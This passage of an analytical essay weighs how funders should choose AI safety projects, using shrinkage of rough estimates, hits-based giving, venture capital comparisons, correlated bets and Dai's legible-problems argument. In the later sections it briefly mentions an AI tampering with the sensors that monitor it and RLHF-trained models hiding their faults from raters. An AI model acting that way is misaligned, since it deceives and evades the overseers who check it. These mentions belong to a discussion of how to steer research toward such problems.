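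When a funder picks the project with the highest estimate from three equally good ones, that estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average, where a standard error is the typical size of a mistake in one estimate. The overestimate shrinks when the projects differ in true value. If their true values are one standard error apart, it averages 0.54 standard errors according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, not the 0.22 reported in the original paper. In that case the funder picks the best project 73% of the time.

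The more projects a funder has to choose from, the more it overestimates the ones it picks. With 30 equally good projects, the highest estimate is about two standard errors too high on average. The UK's Alignment Project funded 60 of more than 800 applications. If a funder chose 60 from 800 equally good projects purely by estimated value, it would overestimate them by about 1.9 standard errors on average.

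A funder who picks the project with the highest estimate will tend to expect too much from it, as the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). If all the estimates are equally reliable, that project is still the best bet. But if some estimates are much rougher than others, the roughest are the most likely to be far too high, and the funder will tend to pick the wrong projects.

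In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 15 well-evidenced charities and 15 speculative ones. The two groups were equally good on average and varied equally in their true value, but the errors in the estimates were four times as large for the speculative group. A donor who picked the charity with the highest estimate chose a speculative one 93% of the time. Ignoring the speculative group saved nearly twice as many lives.

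### How much to discount a rough estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which Karnofsky also recommends, is *shrinkage*. It pulls each estimate towards the average of similar projects, and pulls noisier estimates more strongly. Karnofsky compares a new restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with an older one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant's score more. A beer-rating site he describes shrinks its scores by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, to every beer. The same rule would give the new restaurant 3.97 stars and the older one 4.70.

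For grants, the calculation needs four numbers:

- *x* is the funder's estimate of a project's value.
- σ is the standard error of that estimate.
- μ is the average value of similar projects.
- τ is their spread, meaning the standard deviation of their true values.

Assume that the true values of similar projects follow a bell curve around μ, and that errors follow a bell curve around zero. A possible true value *v* is then more plausible the closer it lies to both μ and *x*. Its plausibility is proportional to

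exp[−(*v* − μ)² / 2τ²] × exp[−(*x* − *v*)² / 2σ²].

This product is another bell curve, so its average is at its peak. At the peak the slope is zero, which gives

(*v* − μ) / τ² = (*x* − *v*) / σ².

Solving for *v* gives the funder's best estimate after shrinkage:

*v* = (τ²*x* + σ²μ) / (τ² + σ²).

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's essay.

The earlier figures for proposals A and B valued both at $4 of good per dollar. Suppose instead that a new evaluator estimates A at $10 per dollar with a standard error of 3, and B at $100 with a standard error of 60. Similar projects average $5. If their spread is 10, B's value after shrinkage is

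(100 × 100 + 3,600 × 5) / (100 + 3,600) = $7.6 per dollar.

A's estimate is much more precise, so it barely moves.

| Spread of true values (τ) | A after shrinkage | B after shrinkage | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 7.6 | A |
| 13.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 | Equal |
| 30 | 9.95 | 24 | B |

B's team can't avoid the discount by promising more if the uncertainty grows with the promise. With a spread of 10, an estimate of $1,000 with a standard error of 600 shrinks to $5.3, less than B got for promising $100. Karnofsky uses this result to answer "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens an unimaginably large harm. The harm is so large that even a tiny probability of it seems to justify paying. Shrinkage gives the threat less weight as it becomes more extravagant.

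### How widely projects differ

The choice between A and B therefore depends on how much AI safety projects differ in value. A funder who thinks most of them are worth about the same should pick A, while one who thinks the best are many times better than the average should pick B, even after a heavy discount. titotal's simulation favored less speculative charities partly because it gave speculative charities the same spread in value as the others. If the speculative charities had varied four times as much, matching their larger errors, the formula would have discounted both groups equally.

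Funders can't observe the true spread directly, only the variation in their estimates, which combines real differences with errors. If estimates for projects like B have a standard deviation of 61 and a standard error of 60, the true spread is √(61² − 60²) = 11, and A is the better choice. If the standard error is 50 instead, the true spread is 35, and B is better by a wide margin. Few evaluators could tell whether their typical error is 50 or 60.

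Karnofsky recognised that people would disagree about which projects count as similar, and he thought a formula usually couldn't make the adjustment. He relied on judgement, informed by GiveWell's experience that closer study of a charity usually uncovered "unwarranted optimism". GiveWell does apply some explicit discounts. Much of the case for deworming children rests on follow-ups to one experiment that found large gains in income, and titotal reports that GiveWell multiplies the estimated benefit by 0.13.

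Another problem is that the values of research projects may not follow a bell curve. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this in the comments on Karnofsky's essay. He agreed that donors should shrink rough estimates, but argued that how much to shrink them depends on the true shape of the distribution.

Data from Microsoft's search engine Bing show how much the shape of the distribution can matter. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, analysed about 1,500 experiments in which Microsoft tested changes to Bing on some of its users. Typical changes had small effects, but very large successes were far more common than a bell curve would predict. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, calculated how much to shrink measured effects like these. By their figures, Microsoft should treat a measured gain of 0.054%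 as a real gain of only 0.01%, because luck probably explains most of it. But it should treat a measured gain of 0.081%, which is 1.5 times as large, as a real gain of 0.05%, which is five times as large.

If the values of AI safety projects had a distribution with the same shape as that of Bing's changes, with a scale of 10 in place of the bell curve's spread of 10, B would be worth about $19 per dollar after shrinkage and A about $9. B would still be worth more than A, even after losing four-fifths of its estimated value. So B's estimate should be shrunk under either distribution, but A may not be the better choice.

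A's standard error of 3 has to cover every way the estimate of its *value* could be wrong, not just the error in the catch rate. With a spread of 10, the formula ranks A below B once A's standard error exceeds 9.7. Measurable results therefore give A an advantage only if they also make its value easier to estimate.

### Answering to outsiders

Funders make mistakes, and the people whose money they spend need a way to notice them. An outsider can compare a project's promised results with its actual results only if both are clear. A funder who expects that comparison has more reason to choose carefully and to admit failure. Supporters of measurable work conclude that funders should prefer projects whose results outsiders can check.

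This argument is strongest for governments, which spend public money. Coefficient Giving notes that governments have to justify their decisions to voters, and counts its own freedom to back unproven ideas as one of philanthropy's main advantages. If proposal B produces no theory after three years and $1 million, a private donor has lost only private money, but an official has to explain the loss to taxpayers, who may not accept that a 1% chance of success justified it.

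Private donors need protection from applicants who exaggerate. Karnofsky argues that if donors gave to the charity with the highest estimated value, every charity would have a reason to say it worked on the most valuable problem and to hide how well it was doing. Donors who reward strong evidence give charities a reason to be open. AI safety groups could have the same incentive to exaggerate, because almost any of them can say that its work might prevent a catastrophe.

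However, outsiders can check a funder's reasoning as well as its results. Karnofsky would rather state an intuition openly and let others criticise it than use a formula that is easy to check but leaves out most of what he knows. Manifund publishes the reasons for each of its regrantors' grants, and a funder of B could do the same. Outside mathematicians could then say whether the approach looked promising. They still couldn't tell from the outcome whether the funder had judged well, because a good bet at 1% odds fails 99 times in 100, whereas A's outcome would at least reveal a badly run project.

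### If time is short

The argument from timing has three premises:

1. AI systems may become extremely powerful within a few years.
2. Research that isn't ready by then will do much less good.
3. Measurable work is usually ready sooner.

Google DeepMind's team accepts the first two premises. It is unsure when AI will match people across most kinds of work, but thinks two to five years is likely enough to make research that pays off in that window especially valuable. The third premise is a generalisation with many exceptions (a vaccine trial, for example, is measurable but slow), but it holds for A and B.

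How much the timing matters depends on when AI might fully automate AI research. If a funder paid for both proposals at the start of 2027, A would finish in mid-2028 and B at the end of 2029. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) considers three dates for full automation: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. If it happened at the end of 2027, even A would finish too late. If it happened in 2035 or 2045, B would finish at least five years early. The timing argument clearly favours A only if the critical moment comes between mid-2028 and a few years after 2029, when A's test would be in use and developers might not yet have applied B's theory. Google DeepMind's window covers much of that period.

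A funder also has to consider in which of these futures its money would do the most good. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, agrees that plans using ready-made techniques are most valuable if time is short. But it tentatively concludes that money does more good if full automation comes around 2035 rather than 2027, because new organisations need time to hire and train people. It also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario, partly because a slower transition makes extreme concentrations of power less likely. By that estimate, cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may achieve that larger cut, but it doubts that funders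 can.

Short timelines could even favour some theoretical work. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov argues that people could hand unfinished theories to AI systems, which might complete in months what would take humans decades. The AI systems would use the early human work to decide which questions to pursue. On this view, B's team only needs to develop the theory far enough in three years for an AI system to continue it.

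Several people who replied to Nesov were unconvinced. One argued that AI companies will control most of the computing power and won't spend it on research their leaders don't respect. Another doubted that anyone could trust AI systems with alignment research before solving alignment. A third thought half-finished theory would still have some use, but guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about a tenth as useful.

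Short timelines wouldn't always make A the better choice, even if they cut B's value to a tenth and left A's unchanged. With a spread of 30, B was worth $24 per dollar and A about $10, so B would stay ahead unless the funder put the chance of short timelines above about 65%. With a spread of 10, A was ahead even without accounting for timelines.

Another reply to Nesov suggested that if AI will soon take over theoretical research, people most need a way to verify an approach before handing it to AI. For B's team, that could mean spending the first year deciding what a correct theory would have to predict and building experiments to test it. A funder could check whether the team had done this.

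## The case for betting on rare large successes

In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, which he helped to lead, Holden Karnofsky argued for funding projects with very little evidence behind them. He wrote that the organization was open to supporting work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. He called this *hits-based giving*, which means accepting that most grants may fail because a few large successes produce most of the value. Five years earlier he had defended GiveWell's preference for strong evidence, but the two essays are consistent. If projects differ enormously in value, a rough estimate can stay high even after a large downward adjustment for weak evidence.

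Karnofsky had no preference between safe and risky grants with the same expected value, but he thought risky ones would often have the higher expected value. Strong evidence takes time and money to gather, so ideas backed by it have usually found other funders already. Philanthropists are also freer than governments and investors to take such risks.

Karnofsky rejected any rule that would have excluded the greatest successes of the past. Open Philanthropy would therefore not insist on strong evidence, good odds or expert agreement, though he thought it a bad sign if no expert agreed. He also did not expect staff to be able to justify every grant fully in writing, and he feared that they would avoid a good project because it was hard to explain publicly. In his ideal case, a trusted specialist is excited about someone whose approach few others appreciate, and has already thought hard about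 the objections.

Proposal B, the theory of unintended goals, fits this description well but is a weaker fit for Coefficient Giving's current policy. The funder now asks for outputs that are easy to evaluate and suspects that its own estimates are too optimistic.

### Famous successes and forgotten failures

Much of the case for hits-based giving is historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for crop research for poor countries that led to the Green Revolution, which people often credit with saving more than a billion lives. Katharine McCormick, an heiress and campaigner for women's rights, paid for the early research behind the contraceptive pill when most other funders wouldn't fund it.

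These projects are famous because they worked. To judge the strategy, a funder also needs to know how many similar projects failed. Suppose each project costs $1 million and a success is worth $400 million, as in proposal B. Donors get $4 of good per dollar if 99 projects fail for every success, but only 40 cents if 999 fail.

Karnofsky acknowledged the problem in a footnote, but replied that each donor in his examples would probably have been on a short list of prominent philanthropists interested in the issue before making the gift. That limits the number of forgotten donors, but each donor could still have made many forgotten grants. The Rockefeller Foundation, for example, funded much besides crop research.

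Coefficient Giving's own best-known example has a different weakness, which is that the funder was backing an established leader. In 2017 it began funding David Baker's laboratory, which wanted to use machine learning to design proteins and had struggled to attract steady support for this. The lab's tools are now standard in the field, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Coefficient says its money helped to build tools that contributed to the prize. But the Nobel committee also cited a new protein that Baker designed in 2003, so some of the prize-winning work was finished long before the funding began. Coefficient also lists disappointments, including gene-drive research that has not yet protected anyone from malaria and pandemic-preparedness campaigns that failed to win most of the money they sought.

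A fairer test would start with a whole field instead of its winners. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, an essay that broadly supports hits-based giving, describes a 2018 comparison of seven vaccine research programmes with a charity that hands out malaria bednets. If 60% of people got the vaccines, three programmes were more cost-effective than the bednets, but only by a factor of about 2. The other four did considerably worse, and an Ebola vaccine was 40 times less cost-effective than the bednets. Counting the full eradication of smallpox raised the best result to 30 times the cost-effectiveness of the bednets.

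The answer depends almost entirely on the smallpox programme. A donor who split money evenly among the seven programmes would have done over four times as much good as the bednets if smallpox counts as 30, but only about as much if it counts as 2.

### What venture investors do

Karnofsky borrowed the idea of a "hits business" from venture capital, in which investors buy shares in young companies. In 1999 two firms each put $12.5 million into Google. The stake held by one of them, Sequoia, was worth over $4 billion by the time it sold in 2005. A partner at a third firm had declined to meet the founders.

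In *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) examined US startups that first received venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, but those companies produced about half of all the money returned. The researchers had to estimate many missing sale values, but got similar results under a wide range of assumptions.

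Fitting a curve to venture capital returns also shows how much the largest successes matter. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) proposes a power law, a distribution in which very large values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. On this curve, about one investment in 180 returns more than 50 times its cost. The average investment would return 1.6 times its cost if returns could never exceed 50 times the cost, and 2.4 times if they could go as high as 1,000 times. The investments that return more than 50 times their cost therefore account for a third of the value, but an investor could easily make a hundred investments without finding one of them.

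More recent figures show a similar spread among whole funds. Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* covers 2,906 venture funds up to the end of 2025. Among those that started in 2017, the median fund was worth 1.89 times what its investors had paid in, and a fund at the 90th percentile was worth 4.08 times. Both figures count money already returned and the estimated value of remaining shares.

Investors may earn these returns without being able to recognise the big winners in advance. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at one very successful venture firm gave companies before investing in them. The correlation between score and eventual return was only 0.1, and the companies that did extremely well had not scored noticeably higher than the failures. The firm had already rejected the companies it thought hopeless, so its judgement may still have helped at that earlier stage.

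*Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) tested investors' choices using data on 26,522 startups and 8,249 investors. It compared each investor's portfolio with 1,000 random versions, in which each company was replaced with a random one from the same year, industry and region. Real portfolios were no more likely than random ones to achieve very high results. Even the top-ranked investors did no better than the luckiest random portfolios.

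This is bad news for a funder who hopes to copy venture investors' skill at picking winners, but the test has limits. Knicker and colleagues had no sale prices, so they measured success by how much a company's next funding round exceeded its current one. They counted a company as worth zero if it raised nothing more within three years, even if it had become profitable. Their random choices also came only from companies that some investor had already picked. A philanthropist choosing from unfiltered applications has more bad ones to avoid.

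Karnofsky wanted few people involved in each decision, because a compromise among many people tends to be defensible but rarely extraordinary. Venture firms also leave decisions to a handful of partners. If those partners can barely tell which of the companies they fund will do best, having few decision-makers helps mainly by letting unusual projects through, and the funder has to make many bets.

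### Small first payments

Venture investors usually fund projects in stages, and Kerr and colleagues give a simple example of why this helps. A project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so its expected value is $100 and an investor should refuse it. Suppose an experiment has a 10% chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%, while a bad result would reduce it to zero. After a good result, the project is worth 0.10 × $10,000 − $110 = $890, net of its cost. Since that happens one time in ten, the experiment is worth running if it costs less than $89.

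The same reasoning could greatly improve proposal B. Suppose its first year costs $300,000 and the other two together cost $700,000. The funder will continue only if the first year's work passes a review, which has a 10% chance of happening. The expected cost is then $300,000 + 0.10 × $700,000 = $370,000. The benefit from that spending depends on the review.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected value | Good per dollar |
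|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for all three years regardless | $1 million | $4 million | $4.00 |
| Continue after a review that every theory with a future would pass | $370,000 | $4 million | $10.80 |
| Continue after a review that is no better than chance | $370,000 | $400,000 | $1.10 |

A good review nearly triples the return, but a useless one cuts the return by almost three-quarters because it stops nine-tenths of the theories that would have worked. B has no agreed test of progress, so a funder who adopts staged funding without first finding an informative test could do worse than one who pays for all three years.

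Venture investors have mostly dealt with this problem by avoiding projects like B. Kerr and colleagues describe how investors largely withdrew from solar and biofuel companies after finding that they had to build expensive plants before learning whether the technology was profitable. They moved to energy software, which they could test cheaply. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, found a similar shift when starting a company became cheaper. Investors made more small bets with little supervision, and put a smaller share of their money into complex technologies, because early experiments on those cost more and investors learn less from them.

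Venture investors accept a high rate of failure, but they prefer failures that come quickly and cheaply. If anyone could make money from Proposal A, it might suit a venture investor better than Proposal B.

Staging also requires a funder who is willing to stop funding a project. Kerr and colleagues note that some of the best venture firms abandon an unusually large share of their companies, and that organisations that are unwilling to end projects tend to start safer ones. A philanthropist who likes B's researchers and would renew their grant whatever happened should count the full $1 million as the cost from the start.

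### Science funders that borrow the model

Some science funders have copied parts of this approach by backing focused research organisations. These are nonprofits set up like startups, usually with about five years to build one tool or dataset that is too large for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a company. Backers can tell after a few years whether the team built it, though its effect on science may take much longer to appear. The team has to define its product in advance, so proposal A would suit this model better than proposal B.

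Other philanthropies invest in companies. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation put roughly $150 million into drug research at what is now Vertex Pharmaceuticals, and in 2014 it sold its royalty rights for $3.3 billion. The foundation got new treatments and money for more research. This is another famous success, so it is weak evidence of how such investments usually turn out.

Over a decade ago, the economist Andrew Lo and his colleagues proposed a "megafund" that would pay for many drug programmes at once, so that a few successes could cover the cost of the failures. According to *The Health of Nations Fund*, companies such as BridgeBio and Roivant have used this portfolio approach successfully, but nobody has launched a pure biomedical megafund. One possible reason is that investors lack a widely accepted way to measure the risk and reward of drug programmes. A fund for theories of AI alignment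 would have far less to measure than a drug fund, which can at least use clinical trials and prices.

### When the bets fail together

A portfolio of long shots works only if the bets don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of 20 projects has a 5% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With 60 such projects, it is 95%.

Now suppose all the projects depend on one assumption that is 50% likely to be true. If it is true, each project has a 10% chance. If it is false, they all fail. Each project still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success among 20 is now

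0.5 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) = 44%.

If every project depends on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that at least one project succeeds is still only 50% with 60 projects, and adding more cannot raise it. A funder who splits the same projects between two assumptions, each with an independent 50% chance of being true, has a noticeably better chance of at least one success, up to 75%.

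| How the projects are related | At least one success in 20 | At least one success in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 95% |
| One shared assumption | 44% | 50% |
| Two separate assumptions, half the projects on each | 55% | 73% |

Funding 20 projects that are split between two assumptions is better than funding 60 that all share one. A funder who has already backed 20 groups with the same assumption should therefore think hard before adding another, even if its proposal is slightly better than any other available.

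The average number of successes is the same in every row, one in 20 or three in 60. A shared assumption concentrates those successes in the cases where it is true. This concentration matters because once one team has a working theory of unintended goals, a second theory will probably add much less.

Proposal B has only a 1% chance of success, so a funder would need 230 independent projects like it, costing $230 million in total, for a 90% chance of at least one success. Coefficient Giving could afford that, but would have more trouble finding 230 ideas that don't share assumptions.

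Drug research shows how badly a large portfolio can do. *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics* estimates that about 2% of the biological targets that companies pursue lead to an approved drug. At that rate, the 1,120 Alzheimer's programmes that companies started between 1995 and 2014 would have produced about 22 successes. But *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine* cites an analysis of 244 Alzheimer's compounds tested between 2002 and 2012, of which regulators approved one.

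Many of these programmes assumed that clearing a protein called amyloid from the brain would stop the disease. But drugs with other targets also failed, so a mistake about amyloid can't explain all the failures. Researchers may have shared some deeper misunderstanding of the disease, or each drug may have had very poor odds. Either explanation would produce similar failures, so a funder can't easily tell from the results how closely its bets are related.

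Ten safeguards that each have a 10% chance of failing will all fail only once in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail together. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) checked seven ways of aligning AI systems against seven conditions that might make them fail. They concluded that the cheapest and most widely used methods, which train models on feedback from people or other AI systems, share almost all their weaknesses. They recommend giving special weight to methods that would fail under different conditions, even if those methods are individually less reliable.

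In Dung and Mai's analysis, six of the seven methods could fail if a model generalises from its training in a dangerous way. Proposal B would study this kind of generalisation. Developers could use a good theory of it to predict when several existing methods are likely to fail, so the proposal is more than one additional long shot. Dung and Mai relied on reasoning rather than experiments and call their comparison highly exploratory, but it gives funders a practical way to check for such overlap before making a grant.

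### Where the comparison with investors breaks down

A venture investor eventually learns what a company is worth, because someone buys it, it goes public, or it closes. The theory from proposal B will never have a market price, and even if developers used it and no catastrophe followed, a funder might not know whether the theory had helped.

One reply is *retrospective funding*, in which a philanthropist promises to pay for work after it has proved useful. Investors pay the researchers in the meantime in return for a share of any later payment. The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace tried buying credit for completed projects on a small scale in 2015. Manifund has since run small markets in "impact certificates", which investors can buy early and sell to a philanthropist later.

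Retrospective funding would be hard to apply to B. An investor who pays $1 million for a 1% chance of success must receive at least $100 million if it succeeds to break even on average. The investor must also believe that a philanthropist will still have the money years later and will recognise the success. Retrospective funding is therefore more promising for neglected work whose value becomes obvious within a few years.

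A larger difference is that investors' losses have a limit. As the startup investing platform AngelList puts it, "you can only lose your investment". A commenter on *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* objected that grants can do much worse than waste money. In AI safety, a grant could pay for a dangerous experiment, spread hazardous information, or intensify competition between AI companies. Shares can't fall below zero even if the company causes great harm, but a philanthropist who wants to do good has to count any harm a grant causes.

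Suppose there is a 2% chance that B's theory mainly helps developers build more powerful systems before they can control them, and that this would do $150 million of damage. The expected harm of $3 million reduces B's expected value from $4 million to $1 million, well below the imagined funding bar of $3 per dollar. Few people could say whether the right figure is 2% or 0.2%, and at 0.2% the expected harm is $300,000 and B still clears the bar.

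Possible harm also weakens the case for champion selection, in which one convinced evaluator is enough. Suppose ten evaluators each have an independent 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one. If any one of them can fund it, the chance of funding is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If two must agree, the chance drops to about 9%. So a funder could let one enthusiast approve a project whose worst outcome is wasted money, and require wider agreement when a project might hurt others. The panel that advised on disputed grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round was a step in this direction. Retrospective funding has the same weakness as venture capital, because a later buyer pays nothing for a harmful project but doesn't charge the investors for the harm.

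Kerr and colleagues explain that venture capital firms often bring in new investors at each round, so that someone with no stake in the earlier decision examines the company. AI safety mostly lacks this check. Coefficient Giving supplies more than half the field's money, so a group it funded early may have nowhere else to go for a larger grant. Exceptions include Timaeus, which won its first money from Manifund's regrantors before Coefficient took an interest. Small funders can offer Coefficient a second opinion, but few funders of similar size exist to check its own early bets.

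Relying on later funders is also risky. Startups that must keep raising money can fail because markets have fallen, even if their experiments went well, and Kerr and colleagues think the most experimental companies suffer most. If a crash in AI companies' value shrank donors' wealth in B's second year, a funder who had committed only one year's money might have to abandon a promising theory. Paying for all three years at the start would protect B from a crash, but the funder would lose the chance to stop early.

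### Must a funder chase tiny probabilities?

If a 1% chance of a very large success can justify a grant, perhaps a one-in-a-trillion chance of something vastly larger could too. Philosophers have treated this as a question about values, taking the probabilities as known. Shrinkage only corrects doubtful estimates, so it doesn't settle that question.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999. Then he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so it seems worth taking. After 50,000 trades, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so the person almost certainly dies that night.

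Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- *Recklessness*: whatever finite payoff x a person could have for certain, and however small a positive probability p is, some finite payoff y is so large that a chance p of y is better than x.
- *Timidity*: however strictly one defines a slight drop in probability, there is a finite payoff x and a slight drop from p to q such that a chance p of x is at least as good as a chance q of any finite payoff, no matter how large.
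- *Non-transitivity*: some option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, but the first is not better than the third.

The proof has the same structure as the devil's trades. If a theory is not timid, a large enough payoff can always make up for a slight drop in probability, so each trade can be an improvement. A series of such trades can lower the probability from certainty to any level above zero. If "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than the original sure payoff, so the theory is reckless.

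Someone who maximises expected value is reckless exactly when there is no upper limit to how valuable an outcome can be. In *In defense of fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2020) accepts nearly the same principle, which he calls *fanaticism*, and argues that the alternatives are worse. For example, if the world's total value has an upper limit, then how happy people were in ancient Egypt affects how close the world already is to that limit. Their happiness could therefore determine whether a gamble today is worth taking, even though nobody can change it now. Russell (2021) examined arguments of this kind in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, and Wilkinson has since defended his in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* against objections from Russell and others.

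A funder doesn't need to resolve this dispute to fund proposal B, since a 1% chance of success is not tiny. But B's effect on the chance of a catastrophe would be much smaller. Suppose that chance is 10%, and a successful theory would lower it to 9%. Because B has only a 1% chance of producing that theory, funding it would lower the overall chance of a catastrophe to 9.99%.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that most real decisions involve a small change to a middling probability, as when one person's vote slightly changes a candidate's chance of winning. He shows that theories designed to avoid fanaticism, by limiting the value of outcomes or ignoring very unlikely ones, can still favour such bets. So even a funder who ignores tiny probabilities can't reject B on that ground alone. On fanaticism itself, Tarsney prefers a middle position, that chasing tiny chances of vast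 rewards is rationally permissible but not required.

### Wanting to make a difference

Some donors would choose proposal A over B even if they accepted that both had an expected value of $4 million, because they don't want to find out that their money achieved nothing. They are averse to risk in the difference they make themselves. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that this aversion conflicts with simply wanting the world to be better.

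One of their examples uses a coin toss, with numbers for how good the world will be:

| Donor's choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Steady grant | 20 | 10 |
| Gamble | 10 | 21 |

Suppose that, without a donor's help, the world would contain 10 units of good if a fair coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. A steady grant adds 10 either way. A gamble adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails, so a donor who is sufficiently afraid of making no difference chooses the steady grant. But the steady grant gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20, while the gamble gives it an even chance of 10 or 21. The gamble is *stochastically dominant*, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach any given level of goodness and more likely to reach some, so someone who cared only about the world would choose it.

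The problem grows when several donors share this aversion. Greaves and colleagues imagine two people who can each either save two lives for certain while causing a small side harm, or take a gamble that saves four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If both people gamble, they save four lives between them and cause no harm. If both play safe to avoid the personal risk of saving nobody, they still save four lives between them but cause the harm twice, so the overall outcome is worse.

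AI safety funders could face a similar choice between theories that rest on opposite assumptions. If one of the assumptions must be true, two funders who each back a different theory can be more confident that at least one of them will succeed than either can be about its own bet. Each would need to care more about this joint result than about having picked the winner.

Greaves and colleagues claim only that this form of the desire to make a difference can't come purely from benevolence, not that it is immoral. *Better difference-making views* suggests versions that avoid some of their objections, for instance by comparing the range of possible results without matching them up coin toss by coin toss, or by not treating inaction as the only baseline. A funder may also need some visible successes to keep its donors and staff from leaving before any of the long shots succeed. Even a funder that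 cared only about the state of the world would then have a reason to put part of its budget into work like A.

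## The case for putting hard-to-see problems first

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, argues that solving a safety problem everyone can see may do more harm than good, because companies will then release powerful AI systems sooner. Most funders, whether they favour measurable work or long shots, believe instead that a safety project makes the world a little safer if it succeeds.

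For Dai, legible problems are those that company leaders and government officials understand, while illegible ones are obscure or in a common blind spot. Most problems lie somewhere in between, but Dai treats the division as sharp to keep the argument simple:

1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or let anyone else deploy it, while a problem they understand appears unsolved.
2. They may well deploy it while problems they don't understand remain.
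3. Solving an understood problem therefore brings deployment forward without removing the others.
4. Researchers then have less time to solve the others before the system is in use.

Suppose a company won't release a system until researchers solve a visible problem, which will take six years. Each year, researchers also have a 10% chance of solving a hidden problem. The chance that the hidden problem is still unsolved at release is 0.9⁶, or 53.1%. If a funder's grants cut the work on the visible problem to four years, that chance rises to 0.9⁴, or 65.6%.

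If someone instead convinces the company that the hidden problem is real, the company will wait until both problems are solved. Dai therefore thinks making a problem legible is almost as good as solving it. He ranks it above working on the hidden problem directly, because a company is unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem it doesn't know it has.

Dai's examples of legible problems include models that help terrorists build biological weapons or express a wish to wipe out humanity. He at first gave no examples of illegible ones, since most readers would fail to understand them or dismiss them. When readers kept asking, he published a list of problems he had tried to make more legible. Many are philosophical:

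- Much of human morality may be a by-product of competition for status, so an AI that followed it faithfully could produce frightening results.
- People who gain enormous power through AI may become corrupt, and AI systems may manipulate people's values, even unintentionally.
- AI systems may need to be good at philosophy before anyone can safely rely on them for safety research. In an interview with Dai, Forethought asked whether their wisdom will lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science.
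- Leaders may not realise that they are overlooking important problems. Dai suspects that this is the most important illegible problem of all.

### Looking where the light is

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that most AI safety researchers work on easy problems instead of the ones likely to decide whether humanity survives. He compares them to the drunk man in an old joke who loses his keys in a park but searches under a streetlight, because that's where he can see.

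Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI to reveal what it really knows. She learns why the problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and leaves for another field. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He soon has small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Wentworth believes Bob has done nothing to solve the central problems, but Bob's progress is easy to measure, unlike his effect on humanity's survival.

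Wentworth also thinks researchers flinch from hard problems. A third newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She can't see where to start, so she returns to something easier and finds a reason to think it will help. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a postdoctoral physicist and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

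Wentworth's examples of Alice, Bob and Carol illustrate his theory but are not evidence for it. One later reviewer argued that much of what Wentworth criticises is a sensible preference for problems that researchers can solve. Another found his account insightful, but thought researchers with good taste can also do great work by following their curiosity.

Wentworth's claim is about which problems researchers choose, while Dai's is about what companies do once someone solves them. A funder can accept either without the other. If only Wentworth is right, Bob's work wastes money but does little harm. But if only Dai is right, Bob may make the world more dangerous by solving a problem, even an important one that he chose for good reasons.

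Wentworth himself doubted Dai's mechanism, in which progress on legible problems gives people false confidence. In a reply, he said he worried more that the methods used on legible problems would make the illegible ones worse. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Presumably he fears that such a model will learn to hide its faults from the people rating it.

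### Do known problems delay deployment?

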